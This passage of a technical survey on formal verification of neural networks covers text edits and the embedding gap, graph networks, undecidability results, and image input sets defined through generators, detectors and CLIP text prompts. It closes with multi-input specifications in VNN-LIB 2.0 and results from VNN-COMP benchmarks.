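A small edit can also change the meaning completely. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) generated variations of medical questions by making random edits. They did not add negations, because "pain when straightening knee" and "no pain when straightening knee" may need different labels. They did add negations to questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, since "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still the same question. So whether an edit is harmless depends on the task. Even changing "good" to "best" can affect whether one sentence follows from another.

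Other edits change the length. Adding "please" to the start of "let the van pass the bus" makes the sentence seven words long instead of six and shifts every original word by one position, so the third word changes from "van" to "the". For a network that takes one embedding per position, almost every input coordinate changes even though the meaning stays the same.

### Two words in the two-input example

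Suppose that the two inputs of the example network,

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

are the embedding of a single word, and that the specification permits only two words, with embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1). Since y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, it is 0 for both words, and the property y ≤ 0.5 is true. But the smallest box around the two words is the whole unit square. It contains the point (1, 0), where y is 1. No word has this embedding, so the counterexample is spurious.

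A better verifier does not help, because the mistake is in the input set. A complete verifier will always report that the property is false, which is correct for the box.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the same problem for an input that can only be "yes" or "no". The usual specification lets the input take any value from 0 to 1, including meaningless ones such as 0.97. The user could write "x = 0 or x = 1" instead, but each "or" greatly increases the computation needed for verification, so this is impractical for inputs with many possible values.

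A tighter shape sometimes works. The smallest convex region around the two words is the line segment between them. On this segment x₁ = x₂, so y = 0 and the property holds. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest box around the words is the same segment, because it has no width across the diagonal. To get tighter boxes, Casadio and colleagues rotate their data so that the axes follow the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

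No convex shape works for every network, though. Consider

y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

This is also 0 for both words, but it is 1 at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which every convex region containing the two words must include. To prove y ≤ 0.5, a tool has to treat the words separately. Mixed-integer programming can do so by setting x₁ = δ and x₂ = δ, where δ must be 0 or 1. For a longer list of words, it needs one such variable per word and the condition that exactly one of them equals 1. This encoding is exact, but the optimiser may try the words one by one.

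### Synonyms and enumeration

The first certificates for text covered substitutions, which leave the length unchanged. Casadio and colleagues trace them to two 2019 papers, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* by Jia and colleagues and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* by Huang and colleagues. These methods start from a list of permitted replacements for each position in the sentence. In the simplest version, the tool computes the smallest box around the embeddings for each position and passes the boxes through the network by interval propagation.

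A successful proof covers every combination of replacements. With five choices for each of 20 words, that is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion sentences. The computation grows far more slowly than the number of sentences, because the tool looks up only 100 embeddings to build the boxes and then propagates the boxes once.

The bounds are loose because each box may contain points like (1, 0), and interval propagation adds its usual errors. According to Casadio and colleagues, interval propagation typically cannot prove useful robustness for networks with more than about ten layers. Both 2019 papers therefore trained networks specifically to have tight interval bounds, and these networks had only around 100,000 parameters. Huang and colleagues also replaced the box with the smallest convex region around the permitted inputs. This takes little compute for the first layer, because the tool only has to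 check the weighted sums at the permitted inputs.

The alternative is enumeration, which means running the network on every permitted sentence. It produces no spurious counterexamples, works for any network and even takes account of rounding, since it runs the real program. It is hopeless for 95 trillion sentences, but a stricter limit on the edits makes a large difference. If at most two of the 20 words may change, and each has four alternatives, there are only 3,121 sentences:

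1 + 20 × 4 + 190 × 16 = 3,121.

Enumeration is the better choice when few words may change, while boxes are better when many may, despite their imprecision. With either method, the value of the guarantee depends on the quality of the synonym list.

### Insertions and deletions

There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to delete words from a 20-word sentence. Welbl and colleagues (2020; also surveyed by Casadio and colleagues) used interval propagation to cover all these deletions at once. They required that a model not become more confident as words are deleted. This property tests for too little sensitivity to the input, whereas ordinary robustness tests for too much.

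Insertions are more numerous because the new word can be any word in the vocabulary. With 30,000 words to choose from, one insertion into a 20-word sentence gives about 630,000 results, and two give about 200 billion. Drawing a box for each position also works badly. If the insertion could be anywhere, the third position might hold the original third word, the original second word or the new word, and a box around all of these is very large.

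Recurrent networks can avoid this problem because they process one word at a time and summarize the text so far in a vector of fixed length, the hidden state. ARC (Zhang et al., 2021) certifies LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, against edits that the user defines as small programs. Many edited sentences begin with the same words, so ARC computes the hidden state for each shared beginning once and reuses it.

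Intervals can reduce the work further. The tool can group all beginnings that have used the same number of original words and the same number of edits, and enclose each group's hidden states in a single box. A 20-word sentence with up to two edits has 21 × 3 = 63 such groups, however many edited sentences there are. The work grows with the sentence length times the number of edits allowed. A successful proof covers every sentence that these edits can produce, including those of different lengths, but each box must contain many unrelated states, so the tool may fail to prove a true property.

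In a transformer encoder, the value at each position depends on every other position rather than on a hidden state of this kind, so an edit to the last word can change the values at the first. Methods based on random noise have certified much larger transformers, but their certificates hold only with a stated confidence.

### The safeNLP benchmark

Another approach keeps the transformer out of the proof. The safeNLP benchmark at VNN-COMP, which Casadio and three colleagues proposed, uses Sentence-BERT, a transformer that turns a sentence of any length into one vector, and reduces that vector to 30 numbers. A small classifier with 128 hidden units then predicts whether the sentence belongs to a certain class, and the verifiers check only this classifier.

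One version of the classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which a chatbot may be legally required to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical questions, which a chatbot may need to avoid. For each sentence in the relevant class, the benchmark uses generated misspellings, word edits and paraphrases, and defines the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. The property to verify is that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the correct class. The classifiers were also trained to resist attacks within these boxes.

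In 2026 the benchmark had 1,080 properties, with a limit of 20 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, proving 418 and refuting 662. The counterexamples were easy to find, since SuperSimple, which does not branch, also found all 662. It proved only 161 properties. NeuralSAT lost points for 94 results in the main track, 86 of them on this benchmark.

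The proofs and refutations are about lists of 30 numbers, not directly about sentences. A proof covers a new sentence only if Sentence-BERT puts it inside the box. Checking this takes 30 comparisons, but anyone who has the sentence can run the classifier on it instead. The proof is therefore useful only for sentences that nobody has tried yet, and its value depends on how many of them fall inside the box. A counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and Sentence-BERT cannot be run backwards to recover one, so the 662 refutations do not mean that 662 paraphrases fool the classifiers.

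Casadio and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. They propose that researchers report two numbers, the share of boxes proved and the share of new sentences that fall inside the boxes. To measure the second, they made about 144,500 edited versions of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones. The table gives their results for classifiers without special training. They attempted the proofs with ERAN, an incomplete verifier.

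| Input sets | Robot: boxes proved | Robot: new sentences inside | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box that excludes other classes | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |
| A cube around each sentence, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| A cube around each sentence, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Boxes around word edits (robot) or paraphrases (medical) | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

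ERAN proved nearly all the smallest cubes for the medical questions, but these cubes contained only ten of the 11,209 new sentences. Casadio and colleagues describe such results as "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Boxes shaped by edits and paraphrases offer a better compromise, especially for the medical questions. Marabou, which is complete, raised the shares proved in the last row to 11.69% and 61.57%.

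The coverage figures make the results look somewhat better than they are. They count sentences in every box, including boxes the verifier failed to prove. Also, six of the eleven kinds of edit used to test the robot questions had already been used to build the boxes around word edits.

A proof may even guarantee a wrong answer. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. If a verified box contains this sentence, the classifier is certain to mislabel it. The researchers therefore recommend measuring how often verified boxes contain sentences with the wrong meaning.

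### Graphs: changing features and changing edges

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, and each node has a vector of numbers called its features. In a power grid, the nodes might be substations, the edges power lines and the features electrical loads. In the most common kind of graph neural network, each layer adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours, and a small network combines this sum with the node's own vector. A node classifier outputs an answer about one node, while a graph classifier adds up the vectors of all the nodes and outputs an answer about the whole graph.

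If the graph is fixed and only the node features vary, the classic methods need little change. The edges determine which vectors the network adds, so with fixed edges this addition is an ordinary weighted sum. A graph with 100 nodes and five features per node gives a network with 500 inputs.

The star-set tool NNV has a module for such problems. VeriVITAL's *Graph Neural Network Reachability* introduces the module's GraphStar sets, which extend star sets to features on nodes and edges. In the worked example in VeriVITAL's *Graph Neural Networks*, the user supplies the normal features and lower and upper limits on how much each can change. The tool computes a star set that contains every possible prediction for each node. An edge feature is a number attached to an existing edge, such as the capacity of a power line, so varying it is different from removing the line.

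Added or removed edges are harder to handle because they change which vectors the network adds. Suppose a node has two neighbours, each with one feature between 0.9 and 1, so the sum is between 1.8 and 2. If the second edge may be missing, the sum is x₁ + a·x₂, where a is 0 or 1, and it lies either between 0.9 and 1 or between 1.8 and 2. As with the two words, the smallest interval containing both ranges, from 0.9 to 2, includes values such as 1.4 that no permitted graph can produce.

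Bounds become looser over several layers if a tool computes an interval for each layer separately. Every layer uses the same edges, but the separate intervals allow an edge to be present in the first layer and absent in the second. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* handles uncertain features and edges together over several layers by tracking these dependencies through the computation. Enumerating the possible graphs is exact, but 20 uncertain edges already give more than a million graphs.

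### What no algorithm can decide

So far, every set of sentences or graphs has had a limit on its size. Without one, the problem can become undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case, however long it runs. This is much worse than NP-completeness, where an algorithm exists but may be slow. Whether a problem is undecidable depends on exactly what has no limit:

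| Network | Permitted inputs | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier | Any number of nodes | No |
| Graph classifier | Limited number of nodes | Yes |
| Node classifier | Any number of nodes, limited number of neighbours per node | Yes |
| Node classifier | Any number of nodes, one of them connected to all the others | No |
| Idealised transformer encoder | Any length | No |
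| Transformer encoder | Limited length | Yes |
| Transformer encoder with a fixed number of bits per value | Any length | Yes |

The results for graphs come from Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*. Their proof uses a puzzle that the logician Emil Post published in 1946. Each tile has one string of letters on its top half and another on its bottom half. Given a few types of tile and an unlimited supply of each, the task is to lay some in a row so that the top and the bottom spell the same string. Take these three types:

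| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

The row 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution, because both halves spell "aabbaaabb". No algorithm can determine for every collection of tiles whether a solution exists.

Sälzer and Lange showed how to turn any collection of tiles into a graph classifier that outputs 0 exactly when its input graph represents a solution. In that graph, one chain of nodes spells the top string, another spells the bottom string, and edges between the chains mark where the tiles begin. A verifier that could always decide whether some graph produces 0 would therefore solve Post's puzzle. The proof requires graphs of unlimited size, because solutions can be arbitrarily long. It also requires nodes with enough neighbours to build the chains, and features that can encode the letters. The same argument applies to deciding whether a classifier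 assigns every permitted graph to a given class.

Limiting the number of nodes makes the problem decidable, because there are then finitely many ways to connect them. Each gives an ordinary ReLU network that a complete verifier can handle if the conditions on features and outputs are linear.

For node classifiers, the total size of the graph doesn't matter, because after k layers a node's value depends only on nodes at most k steps away. If each node has at most d neighbours, Sälzer and Lange show that it is enough to check the finitely many trees of depth k. With two layers and at most three neighbours per node, there are 20 tree shapes, none with more than ten nodes. With three layers and at most ten neighbours, a single tree can have 911 nodes, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest. The problem becomes undecidable again if the specification can require one node to be connected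 to all the others, because that node can then have any number of neighbours.

For text, *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studied whether a given transformer encoder accepts any input at all. Many verification questions have this form. For example, suppose an encoder should accept a text only if every key is immediately followed by a value. The encoder violates this property if it accepts some text in which a key is not immediately followed by a value.

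They proved that the question is undecidable for an idealised encoder and inputs of any length. In this encoder, attention uses only the positions with the highest score, and the numbers that represent a word's position grow without limit. The question remains undecidable when precision is limited to a number of bits per value that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

Limiting the input length makes the problem decidable for any encoder that a computer can run, because an algorithm can try every input up to that length. This is rarely practical, since a vocabulary of 30,000 words gives about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ten-word inputs. For encoders at least as expressive as the idealised one, the problem is NP-complete if its size is measured by the maximum length itself. It is complete for NEXPTIME, a harder class, if its size is measured by the number of digits needed to write that length. For example,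 a limit of 1,000,000 has only seven digits but allows inputs of a million words.

The question is also decidable, even for inputs of any length, if every value uses a fixed number of bits. There are then only finitely many values, so the numbers that represent positions must eventually repeat. Sälzer and colleagues note that this has an effect similar to limiting the length. Real computers use such number formats, so the question is decidable in principle for encoders used in practice. But if the encoder may represent positions in any way, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. It therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, which is only widely believed for NP-complete problems.

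These results rule out a verifier that is both sound and complete for the undecidable cases. A sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" is still possible, and it could prove particular properties for inputs of every length.

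## Images and scenes: input sets defined by meaning

Unlike a sentence or a graph, a photograph has a fixed number of pixels whose values vary continuously, so the classic methods apply to it directly. The difficulty is specifying which photographs a proof should cover.

### Why limits on pixels do not describe a scene

Suppose a carmaker wants to prove that a braking network responds to every image of a pedestrian in rain. The pedestrian may stand anywhere in the picture, in any clothes, by daylight or under street lamps. Across all these images, almost every pixel takes almost every value between black and white, so the smallest box containing them is close to the set of all possible images, most of which are noise.

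*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) examines a driving network developed by Audi. It reports that when every pixel may take any value in its range, verification always produces counterexamples, which experts reject because they look nothing like camera images, and some have no texture.

A small box around one photograph has the opposite fault. If a 28 by 28 image is black on the left and white on the right, turning the camera just enough to move the edge by one pixel changes one column of 28 pixels from white to black. The L-infinity distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible, so no useful robustness proof covers this turn. A box that contains both images lets each of the 28 pixels vary separately, so it includes 2²⁸, or about 268 million, black-and-white patterns for that column, and only two of them give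 a straight edge.

To verify a vision network against realistic changes, researchers therefore replace the set they care about with one that they can define. They have used a geometric formula, a network that generates images, a learned detector and a text prompt. (*Lumos* samples driving scenes instead.)

### A formula for moving the camera

Some changes have an exact formula. Rotating the point (x, y) by an angle θ moves it to

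(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

A verifier needs only this formula to handle a point cloud, the list of points that a laser scanner records. The simplest approach computes a separate interval for each coordinate. If θ lies between 0 and 0.1 radians, the point (1, 0) rises by between 0 and 0.0998, and the point (0, 1) moves left by an amount in the same range. But separate intervals allow one point to turn while the other stays still, which distorts the object.

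Linear bounds avoid most of this. On the same range, sin θ lies between 0.998θ and θ, so the verifier can keep θ as a single input that all the points share. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) computes such bounds and passes them to ordinary verifiers such as DeepPoly.

A moving camera is more complicated, because near objects shift more in the picture than distant ones. The MetaRoom benchmark at VNN-COMP therefore starts from dense three-dimensional maps of indoor scenes, from which a program can compute the view at any camera position. The networks sort colour images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 classes. Each instance allows the camera to move along one axis or turn about another by tiny amounts, such as 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. The lowest and highest values recorded for each pixel during the movement define the input set.

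Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the best tools settled 99 of the 100 instances, proving 93 and finding counterexamples for six. A proof covers the camera movement only if the limits contain every view along the way and the map matches the room. It applies only to the lighting and furniture as they were when the map was made.

Each proof covers camera movements of only 0.00001 metres either way, a range of 0.02 millimetres, so covering one centimetre of travel would take 500 such proofs. The input set is also still a box, because the specification lets all 5,376 pixel values vary independently even though a single number determines the camera's position. A counterexample may combine pixel values from different positions into an image that the camera could not produce from any one position, so the six refutations do not show that a real movement causes a misclassification.

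### A network that generates the images

Nobody has a formula for rain or worn runway paint, so Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, learned a substitute from data. They studied a network that steers a taxiing Cessna down a runway using a camera on its right wing. Stating the input set in pixels would have meant defining every image that looks like a runway. The aircraft's situation is much easier to describe, because it takes only two state variables, the distance from the centre line and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway.

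They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each with its known state, and used them to train a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, into an image. The discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from the originals, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for originals. This cGAN has two latent variables, which account for differences between images of the same state, such as how visible the centre-line dashes are.

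The verifier needs only the generator. The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, 8 by 16 grey pixels, so the researchers could join the two into one network that takes four numbers and produces a steering command. The input set is then a box with four dimensions instead of 128, which existing tools can handle.

To analyse the aircraft's whole path, the researchers divided the possible states into small cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle, and the researchers used the equations of motion to find the cells the aircraft could reach one step later. Repeating this proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre line within a few seconds.

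That condition excludes nearly all images. Four numbers determine each generated image, so these images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. Even the training images are unlikely to lie exactly on that surface. If no setting of the two latent variables produces a skid mark, the proof does not apply to a runway with skid marks.

A worse generator can also make the proof easier. For example, one that ignored its latent variables would produce fewer images to check. This is a practical risk, because most verification tools cannot handle the networks that generate images best. Katz, Corso and colleagues had to replace their original generator with a simpler ReLU network. One version, trained directly against the discriminator, showed signs of mode collapse (too little variety in its images). They kept a better one, trained to imitate the original generator.

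To measure what the generator misses, they computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image that it can produce. This check is useful, but the training images all come from one 200-metre stretch of simulated runway, so it doesn't cover the variation that a real airport would add. A proof could account for the remaining distance by letting every pixel of each generated image vary slightly, but that would bring back the 128 free inputs that the generator was meant to remove.

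In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) consider it impractical to formalise the set of all images with a car five metres ahead, whereas the set of all images that a particular cGAN can produce is precise. They accept the restriction to cGAN images and note that safety on those images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

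Cai and colleagues tightened the bounds from the earlier analysis. That analysis combined every steering angle in a cell with every state in that cell, although each state has its own angles. The error is like giving x − x a range of values when it is always zero. The earlier analysis also rounded the result up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues instead added the equations of motion to the network and chained several steps into one larger network. The older method computed a region where the aircraft finally settles that was 175% larger than theirs. They also studied an emergency-braking system with 24 times as many image values, for which the older method could not prove any state safe.

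### Two benchmarks with generators

The taxiing network is now a VNN-COMP benchmark. In each of its 60 instances, a tool must prove or disprove that the output stays within a given margin of a linear formula. If the property is proved, engineers can use the formula in place of the network to analyse the aircraft's motion. The best tools settled all 60 instances in 2026, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The benchmark's latent variables range from −0.8 to 0.8, but Katz, Corso and colleagues trained the generator on values from −1 to 1. The specifications therefore leave out at least 36% of the latent square, as well as any images that the generator cannot produce.

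In the distribution-shift benchmark, a generator takes a handwritten digit and a latent description of a shear, which slants the digit sideways, and outputs the slanted digit. For each original, the specification fixes the image and lets the latent description vary within a small region around a typical shear. The classifier must recognise every resulting digit. The best tools settled all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to eight. The competition's cGAN benchmark, by contrast, concerns the quality of the generated images themselves.

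Unlike a pixel box, this specification makes all the pixels change together. Shear has a simple formula, so it doesn't need a generator, but the same construction also works for changes without such a formula.

Generators also make verification easier, which explains these perfect scores. The complexity results suggest that difficulty depends heavily on the number of free inputs, and a generator reduces these from thousands of pixels to a few values. However, the verifier must handle a larger network, because it also has to compute bounds through the generator.

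### Learning the shape of the input set from neighbouring examples

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, learn realistic changes without training a generator. Their method adds random noise and gives a guarantee with a stated confidence. The standard version of this approach adds equal noise in every direction and certifies a ball around the image, but they point out that most changes in this ball never occur in reality.

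Their version finds the 500 training examples nearest to the input and measures how much these examples differ in each direction. It then adds more noise in the directions where they differ more. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends far in those directions and very little in others. They tested this on 100 photographs with a network that detects smiles. At noise level 0.5, the network's certified accuracy (the share of images with a correct and certified answer) was 92%, compared with 45% when the noise was equal in all directions.

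These two percentages describe regions of different sizes, because the new method multiplies the noise level by the variation among the neighbours, while the standard method applies it directly to the pixel values. The ellipsoid also has no width in most directions, because 500 examples can differ in at most 499 independent ways. The certificate therefore does not cover even faint changes in those directions, which makes it a poor defence against an adversary.

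### A learned detector of the property

The Audi network takes a camera image and computes the next point that the car should drive to. Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove that it never computes a point that would steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. A person can easily tell whether a photograph shows a right-hand bend, so instead of constructing images, they used labelled photographs to train a small additional network to detect whether the road bends to the right.

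The detector does not read the photograph itself. It reads the values n of one of the Audi network's last layers, from which the remaining layers compute the route. The verifier then searches for values that satisfy two conditions:

- the detector answers "yes, the road bends right" for n
- the remaining layers turn n into "steer far left".

If there are none, no image that the detector recognises as a right-hand bend can lead to that output. The method is practical for a large network because the verifier can ignore all the earlier layers.

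Verification still needs limits on n, because otherwise the search includes values that no image would produce. Limits computed from the full range of every pixel are sound but too loose. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the values that occurred on the training images. If one neuron ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes that it always stays in that range. Separate limits for each neuron were often still too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between adjacent neurons. A new photograph may break any of these limits, so the car has to check them while driving and warn when one is broken.

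The proof also assumes that the detector is always right. For detectors that make mistakes, Cheng and colleagues propose weakening the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the detector misses it. This figure can be misleading for rare conditions. Suppose that 1% of images show right-hand bends and the detector misses all of them. Then γ is only 0.01, and the guarantee holds with 99% probability even though it covers no right-hand bends. The share of right-hand bends that the detector misses would be a better measure.

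Using data from one section of a German motorway, they proved the property about steering far left, subject to these conditions. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight when the road bends right, and they suspect the network itself is at fault.

For some other properties, they could not build a working detector. When they tried to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, the detector did little better than chance. They attribute this to the last layers keeping only the information needed for the network's output. This limits the method where it would be most useful, because if a network wrongly ignores something important, its last layers may contain no trace of it.

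### A text prompt as a direction

A vision-language model lets users describe a change in words, without collecting examples of it. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and texts to embeddings of length 1 in the same space. To classify a photograph with embedding z, CLIP chooses the label, such as "a photo of a gyoza" (a Japanese dumpling), whose embedding has the largest inner product with z. Because both embeddings have length 1, this inner product is the cosine of the angle between them.

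Suppose the photograph shows a gyoza and the change to certify is "more triangular". Let u be the embedding of "a photo of a gyoza" and v the embedding of "a photo of triangular gyoza". These two vectors span a plane. Two perpendicular directions of length 1 in this plane are

e₁ = u and e₂ = (v − ⟨v, u⟩u) / ‖v − ⟨v, u⟩u‖,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the inner product. The image embedding splits into a part within the plane, of length r, and a part z⊥ perpendicular to it. Yang and colleagues assume that the plane contains everything about the change and that z⊥ contains everything else. They therefore rotate the first part and keep the second:

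γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥.

The rotation preserves the length r, so γ(φ) always has length 1 and traces an arc on the sphere of embeddings. The arc starts at the photograph's angle, where γ(φ) = z, and ends at the angle of the target prompt or, in another version, of a reference photograph that shows the desired change.

The labels divide the sphere into regions. If two labels have embeddings t₁ and t₂, the model prefers the first wherever the inner product with t₁ − t₂ is positive. Along the arc, this margin is

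m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

with A = r⟨e₁, t₁ − t₂⟩, B = r⟨e₂, t₁ − t₂⟩ and C = ⟨z⊥, t₁ − t₂⟩. The first two terms combine into a single cosine wave of height R = √(A² + B²), so the margin can be zero at no more than two angles in a full turn (unless it is constant), and school trigonometry gives them exactly. For example, if A = 0.3, B = −0.4 and C = 0.1, the margin is 0.4 at φ = 0 and reaches zero at φ ≈ 0.845 radians.

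The method solves this equation for every pair of labels, sorts the solutions and checks the label once in each interval between them. The result is exact along the arc, with no relaxation. With 100 labels there are 4,950 pairs, which take very little computation. The task is easy because the image encoder, the large network that turned the photograph into z, runs only once, and the proof is about inner products with its output.

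In the paper's example, Yang and colleagues rescale the arc to run from 0 to 1. The label "gyoza" holds until φ = 0.77, where it changes to "samosa". For the prompt "a soft photo of gyoza", it changes to "dumplings" at 0.63, and for "a photo of gyoza on a plate" it never changes. "Dumplings" is not wrong, since gyoza are dumplings. The certificate cannot show whether "samosa" is an error, because the model may have mislabelled a triangular gyoza or the arc may have reached the embeddings of real samosas.

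### Do real images lie on the arc?

The derivation does not show that any photograph has the embedding γ(φ), except at the start. This is the embedding gap again, now for images. CLIP adds a difficulty because an image and a text with the same meaning usually have different embeddings.

Yang and colleagues tested the assumption with image sequences that show a gradual change. They generated some with AI models and assembled others from photographs in eight datasets. They fitted an arc to each sequence's embeddings, computed the share of this arc on which the original label holds, and compared it with the share on their own arc. The table gives the average difference for some of their results. The baseline, ExactLine, blends the first and last images pixel by pixel.

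| Images | Change | ExactLine | Arc from a text prompt | Arc from a reference image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Shape of flowers | 19.3% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Generated | Colour of food | 9.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Photographs | Colour of cars | 32.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Photographs | Viewpoint of aircraft | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| Photographs | Background of aircraft | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |

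The text prompt usually does better than blending. The average difference of 27 percentage points for aircraft viewpoint is large enough that a label certified for most of the arc may hold for much less of the real change. Some other entries in the full results are zero, but Yang and colleagues note that an entry can be zero simply because the label never changes along the real sequence.

The test is also more lenient than it looks, because the comparison curve is itself an arc and the test cannot show whether real changes follow some other shape. For the photographs, the researchers used CLIP to help order the images by their similarity to the prompts, so the sequence used to check CLIP's representation of "more triangular" depends partly on that same representation.

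They also offer a more cautious version of the certificate, which assumes that the true embedding lies within a distance δ of the arc. It certifies a label only where its margin over every other label exceeds δ‖t₁ − t₂‖. In the numerical example, if ‖t₁ − t₂‖ = 1, a δ of 0.1 shrinks the certified range from 0.845 to 0.644 radians. A δ of 0.4 leaves nothing certified, because the margin starts at only 0.4. For any labels, a δ of 1 or more certifies nothing, since the margin can never exceed ‖t₁ − t₂‖.

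The user has to choose δ, and Yang and colleagues did not estimate it for real images. They sampled random embeddings within δ of the arc and found that certified labels almost always held, which checks the inequality they had already proved. The gyoza example gives a rough idea of the distances involved, since the dataset images closest to the end of the "triangular" arc have a cosine similarity of about 0.92 to it, or a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.92) = 0.4. A picture of this gyoza with a more triangular shape might be closer, but nobody has shown that one exists. Yang and colleagues advise against treating the certificates as guarantees for real-world changes in general or for safety-critical use.

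## Networks that take several kinds of input at once

Verifying a network that takes a photograph and a sentence together involves the difficulties of both kinds of input and some new ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a typical model, in which an encoder for each modality turns its input into a vector, a fusion step combines these vectors into one, and the remaining layers compute the output from it. The simplest fusion step joins the vectors end to end into a longer vector, so bound propagation and the other classic methods still work. Many newer models instead use attention, which multiplies values from one modality by values from another, and these products are harder to bound when both values are uncertain.

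The formal problem is the same as for a network with one kind of input, because a user can always join an image, a sound recording and some sensor readings into one long list of numbers. The specification is harder to write, because the user needs a file format that keeps the inputs separate, a way to compare a change in one modality with a change in another, and a way to exclude combinations of inputs that never occur.

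### A file format with several inputs

VNN-LIB is the standard language for writing specifications, and VNN-COMP uses it for all its benchmarks. The network comes in a separate ONNX file. A version 1.0 specification is a list of conditions on the numbers in the network's input, written X0, X1 and so on, and those in its output, written Y0, Y1 and so on. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output. Users with more complicated problems had to merge their models first.

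After merging, the tool verifies a different file from the one that runs in the real system, so a mistake in merging can make the proof worthless. Merging is also inefficient because, if the merged model contains the same network twice, the tool cannot reuse the bounds from one copy for the other.

Even a problem with a single network could require changes to the model. In the aircraft taxiing benchmark, the output condition compares the steering command with a linear formula in the inputs. Version 1.0 could not express this. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators therefore added a connection that copies the inputs to the output and a further layer that computes the formula.

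Version 2.0, which appeared in May 2026, gives every input and output its own declaration. Roy and colleagues use the example of a network that takes a photograph and ten values of metadata (information about the photograph), and outputs a bounding box around an object and a score for each of 1,000 classes:

| Part | Role | Type | Shape | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Input | 32-bit floating point | 1 × 3 × 224 × 224 | 150,528 |
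| Metadata | Input | 32-bit floating point | 1 × 10 | 10 |
| Bounding box | Output | 16-bit integer | 1 × 4 | 4 |
| Class scores | Output | 32-bit floating point | 1 × 1,000 | 1,000 |

In version 1.0, the two inputs would become 150,538 numbered variables, and readers of the file would have to know that the metadata start at X150528. In version 2.0, the fourth metadata value is written metadata[0,3], since counting starts at zero.

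A tool matches the declared inputs to those in the ONNX file by order, not by name. This lets engineers rename parts of a model or export it again without rewriting the specification, but it also allows new mistakes. For example, if a network takes images of the same resolution from a left and a right camera, and the specification lists them in the wrong order, the specification still passes every type check and the tool verifies the wrong property.

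Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one specification. The user can state that two of them are the same network, or that they have the same structure but different weights, and the tool can then share bounds between them. Conditions may refer to hidden layers, so a user can constrain the image encoder's output vector before fusion.

Roy and colleagues defined mathematically what each specification means and checked the definition for consistency in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. But the definition takes the meaning of the ONNX network file as given, and ONNX still has no formal definition.

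### What the format still cannot express

Every declared shape has a fixed size, so the user cannot declare a caption of arbitrary length and must write a separate specification for each length. All the types are numeric, so the user must represent words as token numbers or embeddings.

A single inequality cannot mix types. In the example, the image and the metadata have the same type, so an inequality can relate them, but the bounding box has a different type. If one of the metadata values were the width of the usable part of the picture, the user could not require the box to end within that width, because this would compare an integer with a floating-point number.

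Declaring every part as "real" avoids this problem. It also gives the tool explicit permission to ignore rounding.

Small numerical differences can matter in practice. An adaptive cruise control benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 had 50 properties. α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. The latter two therefore each earned points for refuting at least one property that α,β-CROWN earned points for proving. This probably happened because the competition accepts counterexamples that narrowly miss a violation.

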